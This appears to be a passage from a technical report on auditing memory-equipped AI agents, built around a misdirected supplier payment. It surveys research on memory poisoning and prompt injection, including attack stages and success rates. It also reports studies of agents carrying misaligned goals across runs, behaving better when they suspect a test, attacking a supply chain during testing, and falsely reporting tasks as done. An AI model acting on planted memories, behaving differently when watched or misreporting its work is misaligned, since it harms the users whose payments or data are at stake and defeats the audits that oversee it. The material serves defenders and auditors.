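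Deleting an entry would break a simple hash chain. The system in *aiAuthZ* avoids this by chaining hashes of sensitive content instead of the content itself. When the retention period ends, it deletes the encrypted content, keeps the hash and the decision, and adds an entry recording the deletion. The chain still verifies, and the paper concludes that a system can erase content without breaking its audit history.

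Replacing deleted content with its hash works cryptographically, but the hash can sometimes reveal the content. Someone who knows all but the last four digits of an account number can hash the 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the content before hashing, and deleting that value along with the content, prevents this.

Erasing data also rules out full replay, but a company can erase it in stages. It could keep account numbers, amounts and approvals for as long as accounting law requires, and the text of emails for a shorter time. While it still has the emails, it can limit who reads them. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can receive just those three keys.

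### Reasoning that the log lacks

Even a complete and authentic log may not contain the model's reasoning. Some providers return it encrypted or summarised, and Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude it from their recorder, which keeps only the action the model proposed. They argue that the form of the reasoning varies between models, that it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

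A summary of a model's hidden reasoning is hard to check against the original reasoning. Song's proof covers hidden reasoning as part of the computation but excludes summaries written by another model. *From Models to Services* describes CoIn, a method for catching providers that bill for reasoning tokens they never generated. CoIn checks the number of tokens and their relevance to the answer, and it detected up to 94.7% of such cases, but it does not check whether a summary is accurate.

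Providers may change an agent's context on their own servers, for example by compacting it. Bernstein logs every such change that the provider reports and records whether it could have observed any. An auditor can then distinguish a run without changes from one where Bernstein could not have observed them.

Even when the full reasoning is available, it is only the model's account of its choice. An anchored hash chain can show that nobody has since altered that account, but Macar and colleagues' experiments suggest that a reason given in it may have had little effect on the decision. The account may also omit a real cause, such as the stored note. If 9026 beat 4471 only because of how the server rounded a sum that morning, the account could not have included that cause, because the model had no information about the rounding.

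## How persistent memory links one task to the next

A complete, unaltered log of the Hallam payment may still not show why the agent chose the account ending in 9026, because the reason may lie in an earlier run. Suppose the number came from a stored note and appears in none of the six emails the agent read on Tuesday. Three weeks before the payment, while sorting the day's mail, the agent read an email in Hallam's name that announced a change of bank and gave the new account details, which the agent saved. On Tuesday it read the note and paid that account, so every entry in that run's log looks correct.

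### The memory cycle

Most agents with memory follow roughly the same cycle. For the Hallam note, it went as follows:

1. The agent selected something to keep. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four triggers: an explicit instruction to remember, a standing policy in the agent's instructions, a full context or ending session, and a finished task that looks reusable. Here the trigger was a standing policy to save useful facts about suppliers.
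2. A model summarised the email as "Hallam's new account ends in 9026", leaving out the sender's address and the fact that nobody had confirmed the change.
3. The agent's code stored the sentence.
4. Three weeks later, the code retrieved entries that seemed relevant to the invoice.
5. It placed the note in the model's context.
6. The model acted on the note and requested the payment.
7. The agent wrote a new entry, "Paid Hallam €18,400 to the account ending in 9026". The store now had two entries supporting that account, both based on one email.

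Retrieval can follow a rule, such as loading every note filed under the supplier's name, or rank entries by similarity. For a similarity search, an embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. A common score for a request $u$ and an entry $v$ is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

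The code returns the few entries with the highest scores. A high score means an entry covers the same subject as the task, but the entry may still be false or out of date.

### Kinds of memory store

| Store | What it might keep about Hallam | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw episode log | The whole run in which the agent read the email | EHRAgent, which queries health records |
| Extracted facts | "Hallam's account ends in 9026" | Mem0 |
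| Linked notes or graph | A link between Hallam and the account | A-MEM, Graphiti |
| Editable files | A line in a file about Hallam | Anthropic's managed agents |
| Reusable procedures | Steps for paying Hallam, including the account | Hermes |

A vector store is a database that indexes entries by their embeddings, so it can hold several of these kinds of content. Mem0, for example, keeps its extracted facts in one. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store of up to 2,000 text files. The agent reads and edits them with its ordinary file tools, and people can edit them too. Procedures affect behaviour most directly, because the agent carries out their steps.

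A raw log preserves the original evidence but takes up a lot of context, while shorter entries can lose details. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) sampled facts from raw conversations and looked for them in the stores built by several memory systems. MemoryOS kept 98.4% of the facts without loss, while Memory-R2 kept 72.6% and had no entry for 6.6%.

### What memory adds to performance

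*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested three open-weight models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. An agent that kept nothing between tasks succeeded on an average of 40.6% of them. Success rose to 53.5% when the agent could retrieve its past trajectories, but only to 49.0% when it retrieved rules the model had inferred from them, and to 49.3% when it retrieved both. The paper's own design did best, at 59.9%. It stores only trajectories and outcomes, writes new guidance for a task when that seems useful, and discards the guidance afterwards.

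Anthropic reported in 2025 that its memory tool, combined with automatic removal of old context, improved results on an internal search test by 39%. Removing old context alone improved them by 29%, so adding the memory tool improved results by only about a further 8%.

Much of the benefit of persistent memory often comes simply from having access to the history. He et al. compared eleven memory systems with a plain search of the raw conversations. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 17.6% of questions correctly with no history, 90% with two rounds of plain search, and between 63% and 84% with the memory systems. On a harder benchmark, where questions required combining more information, two of the eleven systems beat plain search. When the memory held experience from past tasks, the results depended on the domain. Strategies distilled from that experience could help with web tasks, but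 several methods did worse than plain search on tool use.

Systems can also combine the two approaches. He and colleagues raised the accuracy of one system, SimpleMem, from 73.6% to 82.8% with Qwen3.6-27B by searching the raw history alongside its entries. The Hallam agent could likewise retrieve the original email with the note, so the model's context would at least include the sender's address.

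### Agents repeat what they retrieve

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembles the old output. They call this experience-following. It helps when the old output was right and spreads errors when it was wrong. They ran three agents through 1,200 to 2,400 tasks each, mostly with the older model GPT-4o-mini, and varied which runs the agents added to a small initial memory:

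| Runs added to memory | Health-record queries | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those an LLM approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding every run to memory was worse than adding none, clearly so for the first two agents. The researchers also tested a version of the driving agent in which they replaced each retrieved output with the correct one. When the agent stored everything, the gap between the two versions grew over time, which suggests that the agent was copying its own mistakes and saving the copies. The best policy used known answers in place of a human reviewer, and few companies could check every run so reliably.

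Newer models also copy past behaviour that was right at the time. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models complete a task with a simulated tool, such as a calendar, and then changed the tool without notice. In one test, the calendar's field for participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". The current tool definition listed the new name, but agents with earlier experience often used the old one. The calendar accepted the call, ignored the unknown field and saved an event with no participants.

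Some changes altered the meaning of a number, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest, and the documentation didn't explain which meaning applied. Agents without experience succeeded in 63% of these tasks, those with valid experience in 100%, and those with outdated experience in 23%. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience told the user that the task was done.

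The problem appeared in every form of memory tested. Outdated experience lowered success by 53 percentage points when the earlier task was still in the conversation, and by 20 to 30 points when it was in a memory file, retrieved notes or a skill. Success fell further with more experience, from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. By the same logic, an agent that has already paid 9026 ten times may be less likely to check the number than one paying Hallam for the first time.

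### Adding the store to the step formula

The step formula counted stored notes as part of $s_k$. Writing the store separately as $M$ makes the link between runs visible:

$$(s_{k+1}, M_{k+1}) = f(s_k, M_k, x_k, \varepsilon_k)$$

When the run ends, the agent loses its context but keeps $M$. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe a whole run $t$ with two equations, here in slightly different notation:

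$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, q_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

The retrieval method $\rho$ takes the store left by the previous run and the new task $q_t$, and returns the entries $c_t$. The agent then produces the trajectory $\tau_t$, and the update $U$ combines the old store and the trajectory into a new store. Because $\tau_t$ depends on $c_t$, a run can depend on every earlier run, including the chance factors in those runs. These two equations assume that the agent reads memory once at the start of a run and writes to it once at the end. An agent that keeps its memory in files can read and write at any step, as the first formula allows.

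### Task order

Running the same tasks in a different order can change what ends up in the memory store. Suppose the Hallam agent keeps only the latest account for each supplier. If one email lists a supplier's account as 9026 and another, a routine statement, lists it as 4471, the next payment goes to the account in whichever email the agent processed last.

*RoutePrism* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by feeding memory systems the same records in forward and reverse order, with all the dates unchanged. One deliberately simple system grouped similar records and kept only the last to arrive in each group. In one example, a user asks about the experience of planning a budget with friends. The system keeps the record of that experience in one order, but in the other it keeps a record about later financial activities that doesn't help answer the question.

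The researchers examined 33 questions for which the order had removed exactly one supporting record. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 21% correctly without the record and 88% once they restored it. When they instead added a record that wasn't directly relevant, keeping the prompt the same length, it answered 28% correctly. The 67-point gain is not the average effect of order, because all 33 questions had lost evidence. A second system, which kept the three most recent records, also gave different answers in the two orders, but its average accuracy changed by less than three points because gains and losses largely cancelled out.

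*Speculate with Memory* (2026) reports a smaller effect in a system that predicts an agent's next steps to save time. On one benchmark, accuracy with memory ranged from 38.0% to 42.4% depending on task order. Without memory, order changed accuracy by at most 1.6 points on any of six benchmarks.

### Reruns that share a store

If the auditor's first rerun pays 9026 and saves a note about it, the second rerun will read that note. The reruns are no longer independent, and an early error can make later errors more likely. To avoid this, the auditor should start every rerun with the memory store as it was before the original payment, and discard whatever the rerun writes.

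This procedure measures the error rate given the note, but chance also affected whether the agent wrote the note. Suppose the mail-sorting run saves 9026 in 60% of reruns, and the payment run pays 9026 in 90% of reruns with the note and 2% without it. The rate for the two tasks together is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.02 = 0.548$$

The 90% figure applies to the agent as it was on Tuesday, with the note already in its memory store. The 55% figure is how often the same email would lead to a wrong payment if the agent processed it from scratch. A report on the incident should give the figure that fits the question being investigated.

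### Replaying a run that used memory

A full replay needs only the exact entries that the run retrieved, recorded like any other answer. In a live continuation, the model may search its memory for something new, so the auditor needs the whole store as it was at that point in the run, along with the search index and the embedding model.

Anthropic's file-based memory provides much of what an auditor needs. Every change the agent makes creates an immutable version linked to the session that made it, and the agent's reads appear in the session's record as ordinary tool calls. But Anthropic may delete older versions after 30 days, so a company that wants a longer history has to export them. The memory also has no restore function, so an auditor would have to write the old contents back file by file.

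If the company saved no copy of the store, rebuilding it from old logs may give a different result, partly because a model usually writes the entries. When He and colleagues used three different models to build stores from the same conversations, the entries and the accuracy of answers based on them differed. A model may also reorganise the store later. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a feature in which Claude reads a store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store, merging duplicates and replacing contradicted entries with the latest value. If the old store contained both 4471 and 9026, the new one might contain only 9026. The feature leaves the old store unchanged, so an auditor can compare the two if the company keeps both.

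Search can also return different entries from identical stored text. Comparing a request with every entry is slow in a large store, so many vector databases use an approximate index that checks only a promising part of it. Some of these indexes depend on random choices or on the order in which entries were added. A rebuilt index can therefore miss an entry that the original found.

Compaction on the provider's servers is even harder to inspect. OpenAI can compact a conversation partway through a response, and returns an unreadable encrypted item like the one in Codex. According to documentation quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, one form of compaction keeps the user's messages word for word but replaces earlier model replies, tool calls and tool results with this item. If the Hallam agent had read 9026 in a tool result, the number might survive only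 inside the encrypted item. The company could still save the item and send it back to OpenAI. A company can also have OpenAI store the conversation. It then sends only each new message and a reference to the previous reply, so its requests don't contain the full context.

### Tracing the payment to its source

To find where 9026 came from, the auditor has to follow the note backwards through the runs:

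1. In the payment run's log, find the memory read that returned 9026, and identify the entry and its version.
2. Look up which run wrote that version.
3. In that run's log, find what the agent had read before it wrote the entry.
4. If the number came from another memory entry, repeat the search from there.

In this case the second run is the mail-sorting task from three weeks earlier, and its log contains the email. If a dream had rewritten the store in between, the entry would come from the dream's session, so the trace would include an extra step. Anthropic archives that session's transcript, so the auditor could search it for the older note or the past session behind the entry.

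Tracing is much harder when the store has no version history. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues save a snapshot of the store before and after a run to find the entries it added or changed. They then check whether later runs retrieve those entries or new ones derived from them. A company could do the same by saving a snapshot after each run.

The auditor also has to trace the note forwards to find other payments that relied on it and other entries that repeat it. Deleting only the original note would leave the entry about Tuesday's payment, which also contains 9026. The agent could then read that entry and pay the account again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou similarly point out that deleting a faulty rule does not change the trajectories it influenced or remove new rules derived from those trajectories.

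The backward trace ends at the email. The agent's records cannot show whether Hallam sent it, so the company has to ask Hallam, using contact details it had before the email arrived.

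## Memory poisoning

If Hallam replies that it has not changed banks and did not send the email, then an attacker wrote the email and the misdirected payment resulted from memory poisoning. In memory poisoning, an attacker causes an agent to store false content that affects its later behaviour.

Memory poisoning builds on prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into something a model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. An injected instruction normally stops working once the text leaves the model's context, but a stored note can outlast the email it came from and take effect in a later run, as the Hallam note did. The model also reads the note as established information. The false Hallam email worked without an instruction, by stating a wrong account number as fact.

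### Four stages

A poisoned entry does harm only if the agent writes it to memory ($W$), the store keeps it until a relevant task ($K$), the agent retrieves it ($R$) and the model acts on it ($A$). The probability of all four is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(W)\,P(K\mid W)\,P(R\mid W,K)\,P(A\mid W,K,R)$$

Suppose an attacker sends similar emails to 100 companies that use the same kind of agent. Of the 100 agents, 80 save the false account number, 72 still have it when the next invoice arrives, 36 retrieve it and 27 send the payment to it. The four steps have probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.75, which multiply to 27%. Reporting only the first figure would make the attack look about three times as effective as it was.

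The product covers one later task, but the agent could retrieve the note and act on it each time it handles another invoice. If the chance of this is 37.5% ($0.5 \times 0.75$) for each payment, independent of the others, the share of companies that pay the attacker at least once in five payments is $0.72 \times (1-0.625^5)$, or about 65%.

### What the attacker needs to control

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) describe two early attacks that they consider impractical, because an outsider would need a user's login to reach the agent or its memory store. In AgentPoison, from 2024, the attacker puts entries directly into an agent's memory store or knowledge base. In MINJA, from 2025, the attacker can only talk to the agent, but uses prompts that lead it to carry out a malicious plan and save the plan as experience. Their objection is weaker for a service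 in which many customers use one agent with a shared store, since any customer can send the agent prompts.

The main 2026 studies assume only that the attacker can place text in something the agent reads. Anyone who knows the accounts department's email address could do that to the Hallam agent.

Torres and colleagues tested such an attack on a simulated office assistant that handles emails and calendar invitations. In an example close to the Hallam case, a message announces that a colleague's email address has changed, and the assistant later sends that colleague's mail to the attacker. The researchers combined five memory systems with four mostly small models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and filled each memory store with a simulated week of work before the attack. Across 16 scenarios, the assistants stored the hostile content about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60%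 of the time on average.

Most of these memory systems save nearly everything they process, so the 98% is little evidence of how persuasive the messages were. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite material before saving it, sometimes lost the hostile part. ExpeL also acted on it least often, at rates between 28% and 63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues attribute this to ExpeL's design, which presents memories as examples of past attempts rather than as facts.

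### What agents write down

Agents that select what to save can be harder to poison, but this depends heavily on their design. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. On average, OpenClaw stored the hostile content in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. The researchers then gave each poisoned agent a new task on a related subject. The stored entry affected OpenClaw's behaviour in 17% of these tasks and Hermes's in 65%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

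Both agents used the same model, so the gap comes from the software around it. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save. It also loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads memory only when the model calls a search tool. The two differed most on plain false facts, as in the Hallam email. OpenClaw stored these in 8% of cases and Hermes in 65%. Filters that look for injected commands often miss such facts because there is no command to find. In the email, chat and web tasks, Dash and colleagues gave the agent the hostile text directly, in a block labelled as untrusted, so the rates could differ for an agent that fetches its own mail.

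In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested models used in commercial assistants, with memory set up to resemble the real products where possible. They built 700 test cases from news articles, legal filings, code and other documents, and used language models to refine a reusable attack text. Some attacks were designed to plant a preference or belief, such as a liking for one brand, and others to trigger later actions, such as uploading the user's files to the attacker.

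The table shows results when the model decides what to save. The last two columns cover later tasks related to the planted memory and count only cases where that memory was in the model's context.

| Model | Preference stored | Action stored | Preference used | Action carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 97% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 7% | 69% | 60% |
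| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 67% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95% | 81% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96% | 89% | 85% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored memories aimed at actions, but acted on 60% of those placed in its context. Pulipaka and colleagues call the last column's range of 60% to 89% a retrieval rate in their introduction, but their results show it is the rate of acting after retrieval. When they combined all the stages for related tasks, the attacks succeeded in 41% to 74% of cases for preferences and 3% to 66% for actions.

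The assistant's setup explains part of the difference between models. GPT-5.5 stored nearly every planted preference in a ChatGPT-style setup, but fewer in setups modelled on Claude or Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted attacks aimed at actions even in more permissive setups, which suggests that its training also helps.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of the attacks on live websites. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude with Sonnet 4.6 each stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi stored it in 22. The researchers had chosen attacks that already worked in their own tests, so the trials confirm that poisoning can work on real products but do not estimate how often a new attack would succeed.

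### Retrieval from empty and full stores

A poisoned entry mostly affects tasks on the same subject. In Pulipaka and colleagues' main tests, a separate model chose which memories to retrieve, and it selected the poisoned entry for 90% to 98% of related requests but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. This gives the company little protection against deliberate theft, because the attacker only needs the agent to retrieve the false account number when it pays Hallam.

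Yang and colleagues followed poisoned entries through longer series of tasks. Their benchmark, MemoryDojo, published in November 2026, contains 155 task sequences drawn from office work, travel, banking and Slack. The attacker adds hostile text to one tool result, usually in the first task, and then does nothing more while the agent continues with ordinary tasks. In the banking tasks, the attacker wants $10 transferred to another account.

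The following results are for GPT-5.6 Luna. The memory store started empty, and all tasks were in one application. Yang and colleagues had used another model to tune the attack text to each memory system.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved, share of later tasks | Acted on, share of later tasks | Sequences with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |
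| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |

All five systems were vulnerable, but they lost the hostile content at different stages. Mem0 sometimes dropped it when extracting facts from the finished task. Graphiti always kept the full text, but its search returns short facts about how things are related, which can omit the hostile content.

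Tests that begin with an empty store can make poisoning look more effective than it would be in practice. Yang and colleagues also ran sequences that mixed all four applications, once with an empty store and once after loading about 48 harmless conversations, so that the poisoned entry was one of many memories the agent could retrieve. With Letta, the agent retrieved the poisoned entry in 56% of later tasks when the store started empty. When the store started filled, it retrieved the entry in 8% and never acted on it. With the other four systems and a filled store, the agent acted on the entry in 1.5% to 5.3% of later tasks.

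A low success rate per task can still produce many successful attacks. In Memora, the attack succeeded in only 5.3% of tasks, but those tasks were spread over 45% of the runs, and one payment may be all the attacker needs. A large store might not protect the Hallam agent either. If the code loads every note filed under a supplier's name, it will load the false one however many notes the store holds about other suppliers.

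### Stored but not acted on

In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) measured separately whether agents stored a malicious instruction and whether they later acted on it. In the first session, a user asks the agent to look up compliance rules and save them. The documents it searches include a false rule to copy outgoing email to an outside address controlled by an attacker. Three sessions later, a user asks the agent to draft a status email. Leong tested 29 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, most of them ten times each. Seven sent email to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, eleven did so less often, and eleven never did.

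Some of those eleven models sent nothing to the attacker because the user had asked only for a draft. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually stored the attacker's address, but they almost never emailed anyone, and none of them emailed the attacker in 40 runs each. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send the message, they included the attacker in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively. A hostile memory entry that has had no effect so far can therefore cause harm when the task changes.

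The wording of the stored note also seemed to matter. In the follow-up runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, all 11 leaks came from the 17 runs in which the note was a plain instruction. There were no leaks in the other 23 runs, where the note contained a warning or a request for verification, or left out the address. This is a correlation in a small experiment, but it suggests that the Hallam agent might have acted differently if its note had recorded that nobody had confirmed the new account.

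Leong's design helps the attacker considerably. The user explicitly asks the agent to save rules, and two of the three documents in the collection are hostile, so the agent is almost certain to find them. Test errors can also hide a vulnerability. Leong's first screening left out the hostile documents and found no leaks in 210 runs. An earlier version of the main experiment had a bug that discarded the rule and saved only its name. GPT-5.1 leaked in none of ten runs with that bug, but leaked in all ten without it.

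An agent's first response to hostile text is also a poor guide to what it will do later. In all five MemoryDojo systems in the table, the agent acted on the tuned text more often in later tasks than in the task where it first read the text. With Letta, the rates were 46% in later tasks and 26% in the first. In an article in Stuff, a researcher at the University of Regina describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks. Checks of one step at a time missed some of the attacks because their effects appeared only in later interactions.

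### Entries that look harmless on their own

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, distinguish three levels of attack:

1. A single entry contains the harmful content, such as a false address for a company's software service.
2. The attacker spreads the content over several entries that each look harmless, and the damage occurs only if the agent retrieves them together.
3. An entry has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as the preparation of a monthly financial report.

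The researchers ran 1,227 cases on ten models, from Qwen3-8B to GPT-5, with three types of memory store. Without defences, the agents responded as the attacker wanted in 45% of cases at the first level, 52% at the second and 77% at the third. The test always supplies the triggering situation, so the 77% applies only once that situation has arisen. Stores that kept the original text whole were the most vulnerable, and those that split it into separate facts were less vulnerable.

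Gao and colleagues then removed the poisoned entries from what the agent had retrieved and reran the same requests. Depending on the level, 89% to 96% of the corrupted responses became correct, which is strong evidence that the entries had caused the errors. Attacks at the second and third levels are hard to catch by reviewing new entries one at a time, because each one may look fine when the agent saves it.

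### Newer models

Newer models do not consistently resist poisoning better than older ones. In Gao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 had the highest corruption rate of the ten models, at 67%, and the older GPT-4o had the lowest, at 55%. Leong found that GPT-5 leaked in one of ten runs and its successor GPT-5.1 in all ten. Anthropic's recent Opus and Sonnet models did better in that test. They mostly did not store the false rule, and Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 saved the attacker's address only as part of a security warning.

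The same model can look safe in one study and vulnerable in another. GPT-5.6 Luna saved something in all ten of Leong's runs, but never the attacker's address. In MemoryDojo, it acted on poisoned entries in up to 46% of later tasks. One likely reason is that MemoryDojo passes the record of every finished task to the memory system, whereas Leong's agent chose what to save. The attack texts also differed, and Yang and colleagues had tuned theirs against Luna. None of these studies covers the newest models on sale in December 2026, so their rates may be out of date.

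### How one bad entry spreads

Yang and colleagues also measured how often copies of a bad entry, like the Hallam agent's record of paying 9026, reach later tasks. In 37% to 63% of the tasks where the agent retrieved poisoned content from the tuned attacks, depending on the memory system, the system had created or changed at least one of the retrieved entries after the attack. In up to 18%, all of the retrieved poisoned entries had been created or changed after the attack, so deleting the original would not have kept the content out.

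When several kinds of work share a memory store, an entry from one can affect another. In the MemoryDojo sequences that mixed four applications, the agent sometimes carried out an attack aimed at one application while working in another. This happened with four of the five memory systems, though less often than within the target application. Gao and colleagues also found that hostile entries corrupted behaviour more often when they came from a tool or another agent than when they came from a user.

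There is less evidence about spread between users or between models. Dash and colleagues exclude stores shared by several users from their study. Leong suggests that an entry one model ignores could become active when another model reads the same store, but his experiments did not demonstrate this. Such an effect would matter to a company that replaces its agent's model but keeps the old store.

Procedures that an agent writes for itself can also spread an attack. If an attacker inserts an extra step into a task that Hermes turns into a reusable skill, Hermes may save that step as part of the skill and repeat it in similar tasks. Dash and colleagues got a hostile step into Hermes's stored skills in 58% of cases, and it then affected 62% of the follow-up tasks.

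Hermes also revises its skills as it uses them, and treats steps that ran without an error as validated. Dash and colleagues warn that later versions of a skill could come to depend on the hostile step. This is plausible given the design, but their benchmark covers only one follow-up session per case, so it cannot measure how often this happens.

### Why the rates are not comparable

The studies measure different parts of the process, sometimes under the same name. Dash and colleagues define "retrieval success rate" as the share of stored entries that changed the agent's behaviour. Yang and colleagues use the same term for the share of later tasks in which the agent retrieved a poisoned entry, whether or not the agent acted on it.

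The studies also use different later tasks. Torres and colleagues follow each attack with a request chosen to match it, and Gao and colleagues use a task designed to retrieve the poisoned memory. Yang and colleagues count every later task in a sequence, including many that have little to do with the attack. The 60% that Torres and colleagues report is therefore not directly comparable with the 5.3% for Memora with a filled store.

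When an attacker tuned the planted text to the memory system, the share of later tasks in which GPT-5.6 Luna acted on it rose by 2 to 31 percentage points. Planting a preference for a brand is usually easier than planting an instruction to take an action. To estimate its risk, a company would have to test its own agent on that agent's real tasks, with a realistic memory store.

### Cases outside the laboratory

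The clearest evidence that memory poisoning is used in practice comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking such a button sends an AI assistant a prepared prompt meant to make it remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries and calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning.

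These are observed attempts by real companies, but a count of prompts does not show how many assistants stored the instruction or changed their recommendations. The method differs from the email attack on the Hallam agent because the user's click delivers the prompt.

Other reported cases are demonstrations. Dash and colleagues list attacks on Gemini and Amazon Bedrock among real-world incidents, but in both cases security researchers were showing that the attack was possible. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, from August 2026, covers a threat model by the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text on a web page becomes a stored fact that an agent relies on weeks later in unrelated tasks. A threat model describes what an attacker could do and is not evidence that anyone has done it. Torres and colleagues mention a real incident in which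 hackers manipulated Meta's support chatbot, but they do not present it as a case of poisoned memory.

None of these reports describes a company that lost money because of a poisoned memory. Such a loss could be hard to recognise, because false notices of a new bank account are already a familiar form of invoice fraud. A company that discovers one may never check whether its agent had stored the account number in memory before paying.

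## Risks of memory without an attacker

A stored note can mislead an agent even if everyone who contributed to it was honest. Suppose an office manager has to approve every payment an accounts-payable agent makes. Before a holiday in August, the manager tells the agent to pay invoices under €20,000 without approval until the end of the month. The agent saves "Invoices under €20,000 need no approval". In October a colleague asks it to clear the inbox, and it pays an €18,400 invoice that nobody has checked. The note left out the time limit, so the agent applied an expired exception to a request from a colleague who knew nothing about it.

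### An early warning

DeChant argued in January 2025, when few agents had much memory, that episodic memory would bring new risks. One is sustained deception. An agent can deny everything without memory, but to carry out a deceptive plan over weeks, it has to remember what it has done and what it has told people. Another risk is that an agent may retain things its user would rather it forgot, and reveal them to a relative, a company or a government.

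DeChant also expected memory to make agents less predictable, because nobody can know before deployment which events an agent will store or how it will use them. In his example, a household robot sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour. When the owner later asks for cookies, the robot tries to enter the neighbour's apartment, because it did not understand that the owner had asked permission. Memory could also improve an agent's situational awareness, its ability to connect general knowledge to its own circumstances. An agent that remembered past safety audits might learn when they happen and what they contain, and behave well only during them.

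The same memories could help people supervise an agent. Supervisors can't watch everything it does, but they could ask it what happened, and an accurate history is the starting point for explaining why it happened. They could also add or delete memories to shape its later plans. DeChant argues that an agent's past is unusually easy to withhold from it. An agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact, including facts its developers removed from the training data, but its own history is not public. He therefore wants memories that people can read, delete and detach from the system, and that the agent cannot edit.

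### Deception

DeChant's evidence on deception is an experiment in which researchers pressured GPT-4 to break the law in a simulation. The model deceived strategically about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. DeChant calls the scratchpad a crude form of memory, but it held reasoning about the current task. The result may only mean that a model deceives more when it can plan in writing, and it is weak evidence about the effects of remembering earlier runs.

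*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study by Das and colleagues, who used system prompts to give agents misaligned goals. The agents could write those goals into stored state for a later agent to pursue, even one that ran on a different model. When the researchers disabled the memory interface, some agents passed the goals on through shared files instead. Memory can therefore carry a misaligned goal from one run to the next, but the researchers had supplied the goal in this study. It remains conjecture that an agent would use memory to sustain a deception of its own over many tasks.

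### Recognising a test

DeChant argued that an AI model can know little about its own circumstances unless it remembers past events. Newer models cast doubt on this when the circumstance is being tested, because they can react to a single clue in the prompt. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in which a line added to the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

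Test awareness can also affect what a model does when nobody mentions a test. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits and found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic says little about how large the effect was or whether it improved or worsened the model's behavior.

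A model can suspect that it is being tested without good reason. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people during a security test. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulations.

Memory could help an agent tell the difference. Suppose one task in 20 is a test, and a model suspects a test in 90% of tests and in 60% of real tasks. When it suspects a test, the probability that it is right is

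$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.60} \approx 7\%$$

This is barely better than the 5% it could have assumed without looking at the task. Now suppose it remembers that past audits involved unfamiliar suppliers in the first week of a quarter, a pattern that fits 90% of tests and 1% of real tasks. When the pattern appears, the probability of a test is about 83%. DeChant's narrower point that an agent could learn the regularities of audits from memory is therefore plausible, but it too is conjecture. This possibility gives the Hallam auditor another reason to discard whatever a rerun writes to memory. A note saying "the bank in this task was a dummy" could change how the agent behaves in the next rerun.

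### One user's rule in another user's task

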